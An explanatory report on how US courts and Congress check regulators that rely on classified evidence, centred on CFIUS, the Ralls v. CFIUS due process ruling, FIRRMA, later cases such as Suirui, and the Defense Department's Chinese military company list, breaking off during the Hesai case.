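# How Courts and Legislatures Check Regulators That Rely on Classified Information

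## What are these regulators, and why does secrecy make them hard to check?

A hybrid regulator is a government body that uses civilian legal powers over private parties and bases some of its decisions on classified information or the advice of security agencies. "Hybrid regulator" is a term of convenience that no statute defines. These bodies regulate investors, phone carriers, manufacturers and power companies. Their decisions look like any other regulation, except that officials may withhold part of the evidence from the parties affected.

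Several regulators in the United States rely on classified information. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risk. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses telephone and broadcasting companies, can refuse or revoke a carrier's authorisation on the advice of security agencies. The Defense Department publishes a list of companies that it considers tied to China's military, and a listed company can lose contracts and investors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian reactors and uses intelligence to decide what kind of attack a plant's owner must be able to repel, but it does not publish the details. Federal oversight of advanced AI is taking a similar form, through a Commerce Department testing centre called CAISI until autumn 2026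 and now called CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

CFIUS, for example, combines civilian decision-making with secret intelligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), the committee has nine voting members, and the Director of National Intelligence is a nonvoting member who supplies a threat analysis. The committee has 45 days to review a full notice of a deal and normally another 45 to investigate if it still has concerns. The President then has 15 days to decide. Presidents have issued only 11 orders against deals since 1990, and two of those were not enforced.

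That count understates the committee's reach. Companies filed 207 full notices in 2025, and more than half went on to an investigation. The committee imposed security conditions in 25 cases, and in seven more the parties abandoned the deal because talks had failed or they refused the terms. Only two reviews begun that year led to a presidential decision. Most of the work is private bargaining between companies that want quick approval and officials who hold evidence the companies cannot see.

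### How an ordinary regulator answers for a decision

Suppose, for comparison, that an environmental agency refuses a factory an air permit. The agency sends a letter explaining why, and the company's lawyers can see the emissions readings and engineering reports behind the decision. If the company thinks the readings are wrong, it can object, first to the agency and then to a judge.

The judge applies the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that sets default rules for federal agencies. Under the text on GovInfo, the government's document site, courts must set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and must review "the whole record" or the parts of it that a party cites. According to *The Limits of Deference* (McPherson, 2026), the agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and its choice. Judges look for a clear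 error of judgement, a fairly forgiving standard. But the agency must disclose its real reason, and a court that finds a pretext will strike the decision down.

The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) explains what a challenger needs to get a case before a judge. The challenger must have a concrete injury and contest a particular "final agency action", meaning a completed official decision with legal effect. Some courts have turned away complaints about negotiating positions and press releases. The Administrative Procedure Act also does not cover the President, because the Supreme Court does not count the President as an "agency".

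For a factory with a refusal letter in hand, this is not much of an obstacle. For a party to a CFIUS review it is a serious one, because the committee mostly negotiates and recommends, the President makes the decision that counts, and the statute shields the President's decision from review. McCusker (2025), in *CFIUS Gone Wild*, calls a challenge to the committee's own actions "virtually pointless". (The 2014 case of Ralls v. CFIUS did open a way round the shield for constitutional claims.)

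The permit agency also faces checks outside the courts. A congressional committee can call the agency's head to an open hearing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, and the agency's inspector general, who investigates it from inside, can both examine whether the permit programme works. Reporters can request the file under the Freedom of Information Act and interview the factory's neighbours.

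### What changes when part of the file is secret

If the decisive document is an intelligence report instead, the letter still arrives, but it gives only a conclusion (the factory is a risk to national security) without the facts behind it. The company cannot correct a report it has not seen, and if it guesses at the accusation, it may well answer the wrong one. A judge may be able to read the report in private, but then only the government's lawyers can explain it, and they may not know the factory well enough to notice that the report has confused it with another. The congressional hearing is closed to the public, the auditors need security clearances, and the reporter gets heavily redacted pages.

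Secrecy disrupts the process early, when the company replies, and this weakens the later checks because they depend on that reply. American judges usually decide between what the two parties present rather than investigate for themselves, and here the company has to argue without seeing the classified evidence.

Something similar happened in December 2025, when the Interior Department, which is not normally considered a security agency, stopped work on five large offshore wind projects for "reasons of national security". The challengers objected that the government had described no specific risk and had referred only to classified information. As McPherson recounts, judges in separate cases granted preliminary injunctions, which are provisional orders, and by May 2026 all five projects were moving forward. So the government does not automatically win by citing secret evidence. But these developers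 had unusually good public material. Dominion Energy, for one, could cite numerous statements by the administration as signs of hostility to wind power. An investor whose CFIUS problem has drawn little publicity will rarely have anything like that.

Even when judges can see the evidence, they may accept the executive's judgement on national security without deciding the matter afresh. Lawyers call this deference. In Trump v. Hawaii, the 2018 case on the first Trump administration's travel ban, the Supreme Court's majority held that it had to accept the government's security explanation because some evidence supported it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that "deference is different from unquestioning acceptance". The case was not decided under the Administrative Procedure Act, and McPherson finds no clear standard for what a court should do when an agency cites national security but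 there are signs that this is not its real reason.

### Accountability in three steps

"Accountability" is a loose word for all this. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning. Under this definition, an official or agency owes an account to an outside body, which Bovens calls a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. The forum learns what the official did, can ask questions and demand reasons, and passes judgement, after which the official may face consequences.

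Two details of Bovens's definition of accountability matter for secret regulation. First, publishing information counts only if a particular forum examines it, so an annual report that nobody has the job of questioning is not enough. Second, the official must face a possible consequence, even if nobody ever imposes it. Without that possibility, an official who answers questions is merely being helpful. The body that asks the questions need not be the one that imposes the consequence. Auditors, for example, can usually only expose problems and recommend changes, and they rely on a parliament to apply pressure.

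Secrecy can block any one of these steps without blocking the others. Legislators in a closed briefing might learn a good deal and question officials sharply, but be able to do little with the answers because they are not allowed to repeat them. A court, by contrast, can annul a decision outright, but may know only what the government's lawyers have chosen to file.

### How much of a hearing the Constitution promises

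A company that cannot use the Administrative Procedure Act may still be able to invoke the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government from taking away liberty or property without due process of law. The usual test for how much process is due comes from a case that did not involve national security.

Eldridge, a worker with chronic anxiety and a bad back, had drawn federal disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 the state agency that monitored his condition sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him by letter that it thought his disability had ended. He wrote back to disagree, but the government decided to end the payments. He sued, arguing that it owed him a full evidentiary hearing before the payments stopped as well as after.

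Justice Lewis Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote for the Supreme Court that judges should generally weigh three factors:

- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and the probable value of extra safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of those safeguards.

The Court ruled against Eldridge. It accepted that a wrongly terminated worker might wait more than a year for a decision, but he would receive the missed benefits if he won, and disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need. Mistakes seemed less likely than in welfare cases because most decisions rested on written medical reports, and providing hearings on demand would cost money. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, noted that Eldridge had meanwhile lost his home to foreclosure and that the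 family was sleeping in one bed.

Powell's reasons for thinking the procedure reliable enough matter for secret evidence. One safeguard he listed was that a recipient's representative could see all the information the agency had relied on. The agency also sent its tentative reasons and a summary of the evidence before it stopped anyone's benefits. Powell described the essence of due process as "notice of the case against him and opportunity to meet it", and Eldridge had both, at least on paper.

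When the person affected can't see the file, the risk of error rises sharply, and so does the value of any safeguard that would restore some of that access. But the government's interest also grows. In Eldridge's case, that interest was mostly the cost of extra hearings and of benefits paid in the meantime, whereas disclosing an intelligence report might expose an informant. The test has no formula for weighing these factors against each other, so the outcome depends heavily on which judge applies it and how much that judge defers to the government.

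### Police patrols and fire alarms

Secrecy also makes it hard for Congress to check these regulators. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz 1984) distinguishes two ways legislators oversee agencies, and *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (Johnson 2003) quotes its definitions. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, to catch and discourage violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy, and it responds when somebody complains.

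Legislators tend to prefer alarms because interest groups do the monitoring, and members of Congress can spend their time on matters that constituents already care about and will give them credit for (Magazinnik, *The Bureaucracy*, MIT lecture). On this view, an agency can be under fairly tight control even when Congress seems to be ignoring it. But alarms require, among other things, access to information and standing to challenge decisions in court. Classification removes that access, and a right to sue is much less useful to a party that does not know what to dispute.

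Intelligence agencies are the extreme case. Zegart's *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* finds that secrecy reduces the number of interest groups that would normally press Congress. Even the makers of spy satellites cannot lobby as openly as the makers of fighter planes. A hybrid regulator is easier to watch in one respect, because its decisions affect companies that know they have lost something and have the lawyers and money to complain. But secrecy keeps those companies from telling Congress what went wrong.

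Secrecy makes it harder for legislators to act on complaints about a regulator, because they can't easily verify them. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) models election challengers who warn voters about an incumbent. It finds that the warnings work only if voters can verify them with almost no effort, because otherwise the incumbent can dismiss them as fake. A senator is in much the same position as those voters when a blocked investor says it is harmless, officials say it is not, and the evidence is classified.

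Complaints are also biased. Cameron and Gordon draw on earlier work by Canice Prendergast, who pointed out that people protest when an agency refuses them something but keep quiet when it grants them something, whether or not they deserved it. A buyer whom CFIUS wrongly clears will not complain to Congress. A rival bidder might, but otherwise Congress hears about excessive strictness and not about excessive leniency, which may be the worse mistake for a security regulator.

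That puts more weight on patrols, which few people can carry out. Most members of Congress never see the classified annex to the yearly intelligence bill, according to an article in War on the Rocks, so the work falls to a small group of members and staff. Some of those with access have not wanted it. Johnson retells a story from 1973 in which Senator John Stennis, a leading overseer of the CIA, cut off its director's attempt to give a full account of operations abroad by saying, "No, no, my boy, don't tell me." That period ended with an alarm, when the New York Times reported allegations in late 1974 that the CIA had spied inside the United States. The investigations that followed found, among much else, intelligence files on more than a million Americans.

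### The case for secrecy

Officials often have good reason to withhold evidence. Suppose an intelligence report records that a buyer's chairman promised a favour to a foreign spy service. If only four people were in the room, showing the chairman the report may identify the informant. If the information came from an intercepted call, the people under surveillance will change how they communicate once it is disclosed, and the method will stop working against everyone else who used the same channel. Foreign governments share intelligence on the understanding that it will stay secret, and may share less after seeing it in an American court file. Officials may also need to act quickly, because a deal can close, and technology or data can change hands, while lawyers argue over documents.

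Congress accepted some of this when it wrote the Administrative Procedure Act. The Act's requirements for formal hearings, which Open Casebook's *Adjudication* reprints, make an exception for military and foreign affairs functions. Defenders of judicial deference usually make a similar argument, that the executive has the expertise and answers to voters for the country's safety in a way that judges do not.

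A less familiar argument is that publicity can make decisions worse. Cameron and Gordon review research in which politicians whose actions are visible, but whose results are slow or obscure, take popular steps that they know to be useless or harmful. A committee that weighs foreign takeovers in private might therefore find it easier to approve an unpopular but harmless one. The fight over Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel fits this argument poorly, because politics influenced the decision even though the public did not see the evidence. McCusker observes that the public heard very little about why the Japanese company's purchase would threaten security and a lot about the political advantage of blocking it. President Biden prohibited the deal. President Trump reopened the review and reversed the order, with an agreement that gives the government some rights in the company.

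The reasons for secrecy also apply to only part of a file. They justify withholding an informant's name or the existence of an intercept, but not obviously ownership records, maps, press reports or the company's own submissions, which may make up much of what the officials read. The unclassified record is the part of the file that officials may lawfully show to the affected party. A regulator that withholds it too needs some justification other than protecting intelligence sources and methods.

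## What did Ralls v. CFIUS decide?

In July 2014 a federal appeals court in Washington held that the government cannot take a company's property on national security grounds without first letting the company see and answer the unclassified evidence. The company was Ralls Corporation, which had bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon. Wakeman (2014) pointed out in *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS*, the week of the ruling, that no federal court had previously considered how due process applies to CFIUS. Ralls won its appeal but still had to sell the wind farms.

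### Wind farms beside a bombing range

Ralls was an American company based in Georgia, but its two owners were Chinese nationals with senior jobs at the Sany Group, a Chinese manufacturer. It looked for places in the United States to put up Sany's wind turbines and show American buyers that they worked. In March 2012 it bought four small companies that held the rights to build wind farms in north-central Oregon, including easements over farmland, permits and contracts to sell power to the local utility.

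The sites lay in and around restricted airspace where the US Navy practises bombing. Three were within seven miles of it and the fourth was inside. The Navy asked Ralls to move the fourth, and Ralls did, though the new spot was still inside. In the appeals court's opinion, *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson (2014) noted that other foreign-owned turbines already stood near the same airspace, as the government's lawyer conceded. She inferred that location alone could not explain the government's reaction.

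Ralls had not told CFIUS about the purchase. Filing was voluntary, but the committee can review unreported deals, even after they close. Officials told Ralls that the Defense Department would trigger a review if Ralls did not file first, so on June 28 it filed a 25-page notice arguing that the purchase was harmless. It then answered questions and gave a presentation but, by its own account, nobody told it what the problem was.

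On July 25 the committee ordered Ralls to stop work, stay off the sites and clear away its stored equipment within five days. A second order on August 2 barred Ralls from selling the projects until it had removed everything, including concrete foundations, and given CFIUS ten business days to object to the buyer. Neither order identified the threat or the evidence for it. Ralls sued in September and asked for emergency relief so it could resume building and claim about $25 million in federal tax credits. According to Stoel Rives' *CFIUS Intervenes in Chinese-Owned Wind Project*, Ralls withdrew that request after the committee agreed to let some preliminary construction resume.

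Nine days later, on September 28, President Obama prohibited the purchase. He found "credible evidence" that Ralls might take action that threatened national security, and he gave the company 90 days to sell what it had bought. He also ordered Ralls to clear the sites and barred it from supplying Sany equipment to anyone for use there.

The trial court dismissed the whole case in two stages during 2013. On the due process claim, the judge reasoned that Ralls had bought the projects knowing that a President might veto the deal, and could have asked for clearance beforehand but didn't. The judge thought Ralls had received a fair hearing in any case, because it knew about the review and had been able to present its side.

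### Why the bar on judicial review did not end the case

Under the statute, the President's actions to block a deal and the findings behind them "shall not be subject to judicial review". The government argued that this covered everything the President did in the case, including his decision not to tell Ralls more. Henderson read the words more narrowly, as barring review only of the final decision to suspend or prohibit a transaction. Ralls was challenging the procedure that came before that decision.

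The narrow reading rests on a strong presumption that Congress did not mean to shut out constitutional claims. Overcoming it requires "clear and convincing" evidence, and Henderson found none in the statute or its history. One precedent was quite close to Ralls's situation. Congress had set up a commission to compensate Micronesians for injuries in the Second World War and made its awards "final and conclusive", but the appeals court still heard a claimant's complaint that the commission had relied on secret evidence.

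The government argued, as a fallback, that Congress meant to oversee CFIUS itself, through the reports it receives. But the reports on presidential decisions came once a year, after the fact, and Henderson doubted that lawmakers who had required so little reporting meant to take over the courts' traditional job of policing government procedure.

Another obstacle was the political question doctrine, which keeps judges out of decisions that the Constitution leaves to the President or Congress. The court relied on its earlier cases on foreign terrorist organisations. The Secretary of State can put a group on the terrorist list after finding that it is foreign, that it engages in terrorism and that it threatens American security. In those cases, the court had agreed to review the first two findings but not the one on security. It could likewise review Ralls's claim, because Ralls did not dispute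 that its wind farms were a threat. Ralls argued that it should have been told the government's reasons before the President decided.

### Owning something the government can take

Ralls also had to show that it had property at stake, because the Fifth Amendment guarantees due process only when the government deprives someone of life, liberty or property. The trial judge had ruled that it did not, even though it had paid for four wind-farm projects, reasoning that anyone who buys an American business with foreign money knows the government might take it away.

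Henderson rejected this argument. Oregon law recognised Ralls's interests as property, and they became fully Ralls's own when the deal closed. The government cannot weaken a property right by announcing in advance that it may take the property later. Ralls also had not given up any rights by failing to file first, since the committee's regulations let a buyer file before or after the deal closed.

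This part of the ruling helps some buyers much more than others. Many companies file before closing, when the buyer may hold only a contract, or not even that. Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* observed that the court had not directly decided whether a binding contract is enough for constitutional protection. Henderson quoted an old Supreme Court line that valid contracts are property, which would help a buyer argue that it is. Akin Gump's *Court Orders CFIUS to Increase Transparency but Rejects Review of Presidential Determination* (2014) predicted that some parties would try to acquire property before filing to gain that protection. Doing so is risky because the President could then order them to sell the property.

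Buyers who completed their purchases long ago are best placed to use the ruling. In January 2026, President Trump cited Chinese control of HieFo, a Californian photonics company, when he ordered it to give up a chip business it had bought almost two years earlier, according to Arnold & Porter's *Executive Order Requires Chinese-Controlled Firm’s Divestment of EMCORE Corporation’s Digital Chips Business* (2026).

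### What the government owed, and what it did not

Henderson set out the three factors from Mathews v. Eldridge. Rather than weigh them one at a time, she relied on the terrorist-list cases, in which her court had already considered those factors for a party facing secret evidence.

In the leading case, decided in 2001, an Iranian opposition group stood to lose access to a small bank account. The court accepted that the government's national security interest was "compelling", but still required the State Department to give the group notice, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply before designating it a terrorist organization. It was hard to explain why a wind-farm company with $6 million at stake should not have the same rights.

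Before the President issued his order, the government owed Ralls notice of the proposed action, access to the unclassified evidence that officials had relied on, and a chance to rebut that evidence. The committee could provide all three on the President's behalf.

The meeting and the 25-page notice did not count as a chance to rebut, because Ralls did not know what concerns it had to address. A company in that position might try to prove that its turbines are safe when officials are worried about who will visit the site. Henderson called the failure to give Ralls a chance to rebut a "clear constitutional violation", although she was unsure that a better procedure would have changed the President's mind. A company can challenge the denial of a chance to respond without proving that its response would have changed the outcome.

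The court said due process does not require the government to disclose classified evidence. National security justified withholding that evidence, but not the rest of the file. The President also did not have to explain his thinking on sensitive questions, and no court would review whether he was right about the threat. Ralls had not appealed the dismissal of its claims that the order exceeded the President's powers and treated the company unequally.

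The court also revived Ralls's challenge to the committee's own August order, which the trial judge had dismissed as moot because the President's order had replaced it. The committee's order had lasted 57 days, and no such order could then last more than 90. Nobody could take a case to the Supreme Court that fast, so unless judges made an exception to mootness, they would never review one. (Today's longer deadlines allow about 120 days, which is still not nearly enough.) But the court left the central question, whether CFIUS had the power to issue such an order, for the trial judge to decide.

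### 3,487 pages and a sale

The case went back to the trial court, which in November 2014 ordered CFIUS to give Ralls the unclassified material. The government had to list anything it withheld under executive privilege, which protects confidential deliberations, and give reasons that Ralls could contest. Ralls could then reply in writing, and CFIUS would send a new recommendation to the President, who would reaffirm, revise or withdraw the order against the purchase. According to the law-firm note *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*, the court meanwhile refused to let Ralls sell its projects, worth $6 million, for $50,000.

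On November 21, CFIUS produced 3,487 pages and claimed privilege over portions of only two documents. A Mondaq article called the narrow privilege claim rather surprising, because no one had previously made CFIUS share the factual evidence behind a decision. The order to sell remained in effect.

No court ruled on the rest of the case. Ralls and the government settled on November 4, 2015, according to Welitzkin (2015), *Lawsuit settlement seen as unlikely to affect CFIUS*. They did not publish the full terms, but Ralls announced that it could sell the development rights to an investor named Xieuxin Tang and use Sany turbines in its other American projects, as Martin (2015) reported in *CFIUS*. The government had previously objected to this buyer, according to North American Windpower's *Wind Developer Ralls Corp. vs. U.S. Government*. fDi Intelligence, a magazine on foreign investment, cited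 Chinese state television as reporting that Tang was an Atlanta physician and that CFIUS had already approved wind-farm purchases by Ralls in Colorado and Texas.

Ralls did badly if judged by what it set out to keep. After three years of litigation, it had a buyer of its choice, many documents and some reassurance about future deals. Nobody has disclosed whether it received any money. Sany may have gained more from the case. Steptoe's *Ralls and US Government Settle Only CFIUS Suit in History* mentions Chinese observers who thought that beating the American government in court had improved the group's standing at home.

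Steptoe suggests that the government settled partly because the trial judge might have ruled that CFIUS could not issue orders without the President. Stephen Heifetz, a Steptoe partner who had once represented the Department of Homeland Security on the committee, made the same point to fDi Intelligence. The appeals court's ruling probably most benefited the next company to face a presidential order.

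### What Congress changed in 2018

Congress overhauled the CFIUS statute in the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA). It kept the sentence that bars review of the President's actions and findings, but added no bar on constitutional claims, although Ralls had shown that courts would hear them unless Congress clearly forbade it. It also added provisions, now in the U.S. Code's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers*, on where a company can sue and how judges handle secret evidence.

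A company can now challenge an action or finding under the statute only in the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that decided Ralls. If the judges decide they need classified or otherwise protected information from the record, the government submits it ex parte and in camera, meaning the judges read it in private and the company never sees it. The court must keep the information under seal. Congress also exempted these suits from several provisions of the surveillance laws, including duties to notify people when the government intends to use intercepted communications against them.

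Going straight to the D.C. Circuit saves time and puts the case before judges who know the subject. But it removes the trial court, which in Ralls ordered the government to produce the documents and list the privileged material, and would have settled any arguments about that material. Appeals courts normally work from a record that someone else has already assembled. If a company disputes what officials left out of that record, it now has no obvious place to resolve the dispute.

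### The suits since Ralls

In November 2020, TikTok and its Chinese owner, ByteDance, asked the D.C. Circuit to review President Trump's order that ByteDance give up TikTok's American business. Trump had issued the order on the ground that ByteDance's earlier purchase of the app Musical.ly threatened national security. The companies argued, among other things, that the government had denied them due process. In February 2021, after a new administration took office, the court put the case on hold while the two sides negotiated. Congress passed a separate law in 2024 to force a sale, and the Supreme Court's later TikTok decision concerned that law, not Trump's CFIUS order.

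U.S. Steel and Nippon Steel sued in January 2025, three days after President Biden blocked their merger. Unlike Ralls, they argued that they had not received a real review because the result was decided in advance. Biden had said publicly in March 2024, well before CFIUS finished its review, that U.S. Steel should stay in American hands. The case might have become important, because the right to answer the evidence, which Ralls gives companies, is of little use if the President has already promised someone a result. The judges might also have had to decide whether a contract counts as property, since the companies had signed a merger agreement but had not completed the purchase. But President Trump reopened the review and let the merger go ahead in June 2025, before the court had ruled on either question.

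Only one court has tested CFIUS's procedures since Ralls, and it did so because the government sued. In 2020 Suirui, a Chinese company, bought Jupiter Systems, a Californian maker of video walls whose customers include American defence and intelligence agencies, without notifying CFIUS. The committee asked for a filing in 2024, and in July 2025 President Trump gave Suirui 120 days to sell. Suirui missed the deadline, even after an extension, and in February 2026 the Justice Department filed what it described as the first suit to enforce such an order. The Congressional Research Service's account of the case, *The Department of Justice’s First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026), shows how much of Ralls survived the new statute.

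Suirui argued in its defence that CFIUS had given it only a summary of the evidence, when Ralls entitled it to the unclassified record itself. The Justice Department replied that the trial court could not consider this argument, because under FIRRMA any challenge belonged in the D.C. Circuit. The judge disagreed, reasoning that nothing in the statute stops a company from raising a constitutional defence when the government sues it. But the judge found that Suirui had probably received enough process, and in May 2026 put Jupiter under the control of a receiver, an outside manager who answers to the court.

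After the Ralls decision, CFIUS began sending "due process letters" that describe its concerns and provide, as far as it can, the unclassified information behind them, according to Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026). The judge found that the letters Suirui received had disclosed both the concerns and the evidence, and that Suirui had been able to reply at length. Suirui got much more than Ralls did in 2012, but it may have gotten less than the Ralls opinion requires. Henderson wrote of "access to the unclassified evidence", and Ralls eventually received thousands of pages of it. An official who writes a summary chooses what to include, and a company can't easily spot a mistake in a document it hasn't seen. The judge's ruling was preliminary, and Suirui's appeal was still pending in the D.C. Circuit in early July 2026.

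To get a receiver appointed, though, the government had to offer evidence that it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The judge did not accept the President's unreviewable finding as enough. Most of the government's evidence concerned what Suirui's control of Jupiter would make possible, and the judge did not require proof that Suirui had done anything wrong. Freshfields calls arguing with CFIUS about such risks "shadowboxing with hypotheticals".

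Other companies have had little reason to bring similar suits. Fenwick's *And Then There Were 10* (2025) counted the Suirui order as only the tenth of its kind, so few companies are in a position to invoke Ralls. Those that are can expect documents and another chance to write to the committee, but the same officials may then make the same recommendation. Lawsuits also take longer than companies can delay a deal. Ralls spent more than three years in court. During that time, it also tried to undo its purchase of the wind farms by suing the Greek company that had sold them. A Washington court dismissed that suit for lack of jurisdiction, and Ralls had to start again in New York, the Project Finance NewsWire reported. Jupiter's receiver warned in June 2026 that the company would run out of cash by mid-July.

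### Does the ruling reward overclassification?

If officials have to disclose only what is unclassified, they have a reason to classify more. Akin Gump raised this objection within a week of the decision, arguing that a committee that wants to withhold something from a company can rely more heavily on classified sources. Officials could do this without classifying any public documents. They could cite an intelligence assessment for a fact that also appears in a company register, and leave the register out of the file.

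People who knew the committee's work thought there would be little to disclose anyway. Nova Daly, a former head of CFIUS at the Treasury, said in remarks that Inside Defense reprinted that "there isn't a lot of non-deliberative information that's not classified" or derived from classified material. He said the threat assessment is always classified, and the assessment of the American company's vulnerabilities can be. Scott Flicker, a lawyer who handles CFIUS cases, asked what companies were "going to do with unclassified information based on a partial record".

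The 3,487 pages seem to answer Daly well, at least on quantity, but they are a weaker answer to the charge of overclassification. Officials assembled that file in 2012, before they knew a court would make them share it, so it cannot show how they behave now that they know. Testing that would require comparing files from before and after 2014, which outsiders can't do. The Suirui letters are the best later evidence, and the complaint about them was that CFIUS had summarised unclassified material, not that it had classified too much.

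Defenders of the ruling can fairly argue that if the court had ordered the government to disclose classified evidence whenever property was at stake, a hostile state could have bought a small company near a base to find out what American intelligence knew. A more modest remedy would be for a judge to check whether officials had a good reason to classify a particular document. FIRRMA lets judges read protected information when it is necessary to resolve the challenge, but Congress did not tell them to test the classification or to order a better summary for the company. So the incentive that Akin Gump identified is real, and so far nobody outside the government can tell how often officials act on it.

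### Does it intrude on the President's judgement?

The government argued that the court should stay out of this area entirely. It objected in its brief that Ralls wanted judges to rule on how far a President must involve a foreign buyer in his thinking about national security, and how much of that thinking he must disclose. On this view, a right to see the evidence is an indirect way of getting judicial review that is forbidden. Once a company has the file, it can show the public that the case against it is thin, even if no judge can do anything about it.

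This is partly true, since evidence reveals something about reasoning, and a President who knows that a company will read the file may decide differently. But the ruling puts little burden on him. Henderson answered that the President need only let the committee share unclassified facts and need not explain what he made of them. He can still block the deal after hearing the company's reply. If a document would expose confidential advice, the government can claim executive privilege, as it did in Ralls for parts of two documents out of thousands of pages.

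The opposite complaint, that Ralls protects companies too little, has more to support it. The company's rebuttal goes to the same officials who have already made up their minds, and because the final decision can't be reviewed, no judge will ask whether they took the rebuttal seriously. An environmental agency that ignored a factory's evidence would risk losing in court, but CFIUS doesn't run that risk if it has followed the required procedures. Ralls does make it harder for the committee to act on a simple factual mistake, such as confusing two companies with similar names, if the mistake appears in the unclassified part of the file. It does very little for a company that disagrees with the government about how dangerous the facts are.

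### Deals that never reach a judge

CFIUS attaches security conditions to far more deals than the President blocks. These conditions usually take the form of a mitigation agreement, a contract that the companies sign in return for clearance. The companies might promise, for instance, to keep certain data in the United States or to let only American citizens run a sensitive part of the business.

Companies hardly ever take these agreements to court. The government can say that they consented by signing, and a company that sues over its conditions risks losing the clearance it bargained for. A buyer that can't accept the terms usually abandons the deal, which leaves no order to challenge. As Akin Gump noted, the protections in Ralls formally apply before a presidential order, and most cases end well before that. But Henderson wrote that a mitigation order may affect property interests, so a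 company could argue that it is entitled to the evidence at that stage too. Ralls's own challenge to the committee's orders might have resolved the question, but it ended with the settlement.

The committee's bargaining position depends on that unsettled question. Steptoe explains that companies once had some leverage because, if they refused the committee's terms, officials had to seek the President's support, which was not easy to get. The committee therefore often had good reason to accept less than it wanted. When CFIUS began issuing orders on its own authority, companies had less reason to hold out and officials had less reason to compromise. The statute authorises the committee to "negotiate, enter into or impose" conditions, which favours the government's reading, but many lawyers in the field doubted at the time of the settlement that the statute went as far as CFIUS claimed.

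Companies therefore negotiate over evidence they may not have seen, with officials who can threaten to issue an order. The courts in Ralls did not decide whether such an order was legal. Some of the resulting conditions may be sensible and others excessive, but judges don't see either kind, and the buyer has agreed to keep them confidential or has moved on to another deal.

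## Do companies on security lists get the same rights?

Companies on the U.S. Defense Department's list of "Chinese military companies" now have the right that Ralls won, to see the unclassified evidence and answer it before the government acts. The D.C. Circuit confirmed this in August 2026. A judge can also decide under the Administrative Procedure Act whether the evidence supports a listing. Ralls lacked that protection because Congress shielded the President's CFIUS orders from review. Listed companies also have more reason to sue, because the listing is public and there is no clearance that a lawsuit might put at risk.

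### The terrorist-list cases

Before ruling on the Defense Department's list in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) revisited two of the terrorist-list cases that *Ralls* relied on.

The three steps that the government owed Ralls come from a 2001 case, National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State. The government must take them once the Secretary of State has tentatively decided to list an organisation, and the organisation's reply can be in writing. The Secretary can postpone them only by showing a particular reason why warning the organisation would harm American security or foreign policy. As an example, the court cited a 1988 case in which the government had closed a Palestinian information office without a prior hearing because it needed to act quickly in a volatile diplomatic situation.

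In 2010 the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran challenged the State Department's refusal to take it off the list. The department had let the group submit evidence in its own favour, but had shown it the unclassified file only after the refusal was final. The court held that the group also needed a chance to answer the government's evidence.

Neither ruling took a group off the list. The court left both designations in place while the State Department corrected its procedure.

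### What the Defense Department's list does

Congress first told the Defense Department to identify Chinese military companies in 1998 and has widened the definition several times since. The current list is named after Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explains in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) that the list covers companies that the Chinese military or certain state bodies own or control, and civilian companies that contribute to China's defence industry. In December 2024 Congress added companies "affiliated with" those bodies, defining affiliation as a close association, formal or informal.

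The department must revise the list at least once a year, send classified and unclassified versions to the armed services committees, and publish the unclassified one. Since the 2024 changes it has also had to publish a reason for each entry, but the reasons are short. In the Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), the entry for Baidu, the search-engine company, is two sentences long. In it, the department asserts that Baidu is indirectly affiliated with the commission that oversees state-owned companies and affiliated with the industry ministry, but gives no facts.

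The list began as little more than a report to Congress, but legislators have since attached penalties to it. Since June 30, 2026, the Defense Department has generally been unable to buy directly from listed companies. A year later, the ban will extend to listed companies' products that the department buys through other contractors. The Departments of Homeland Security and Energy cannot give listed companies certain contracts, grants or loans. For biotechnology companies, a listing is also a step towards a wider ban under the BIOSECURE Act, which will eventually stop federal agencies, and companies doing federally funded work, from using a banned firm's services. Private customers' reactions can do much more damage than the ban on direct purchases, which the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2026) thought might have little immediate effect, given the kinds of companies on the list.

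### How Hesai won

Hesai, a Shanghai company whose shares trade on Nasdaq, makes lidar sensors, which use laser pulses to map a car's surroundings. The Defense Department listed it in January 2024. In March Hesai sent the department a detailed rebuttal with a sworn statement from its chief executive, and in May it sued. The trial judge refused to add the rebuttal to the record because the department had made its decision before receiving it, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025). Hesai could hardly have sent it sooner, because it learned of the listing from the public announcement.

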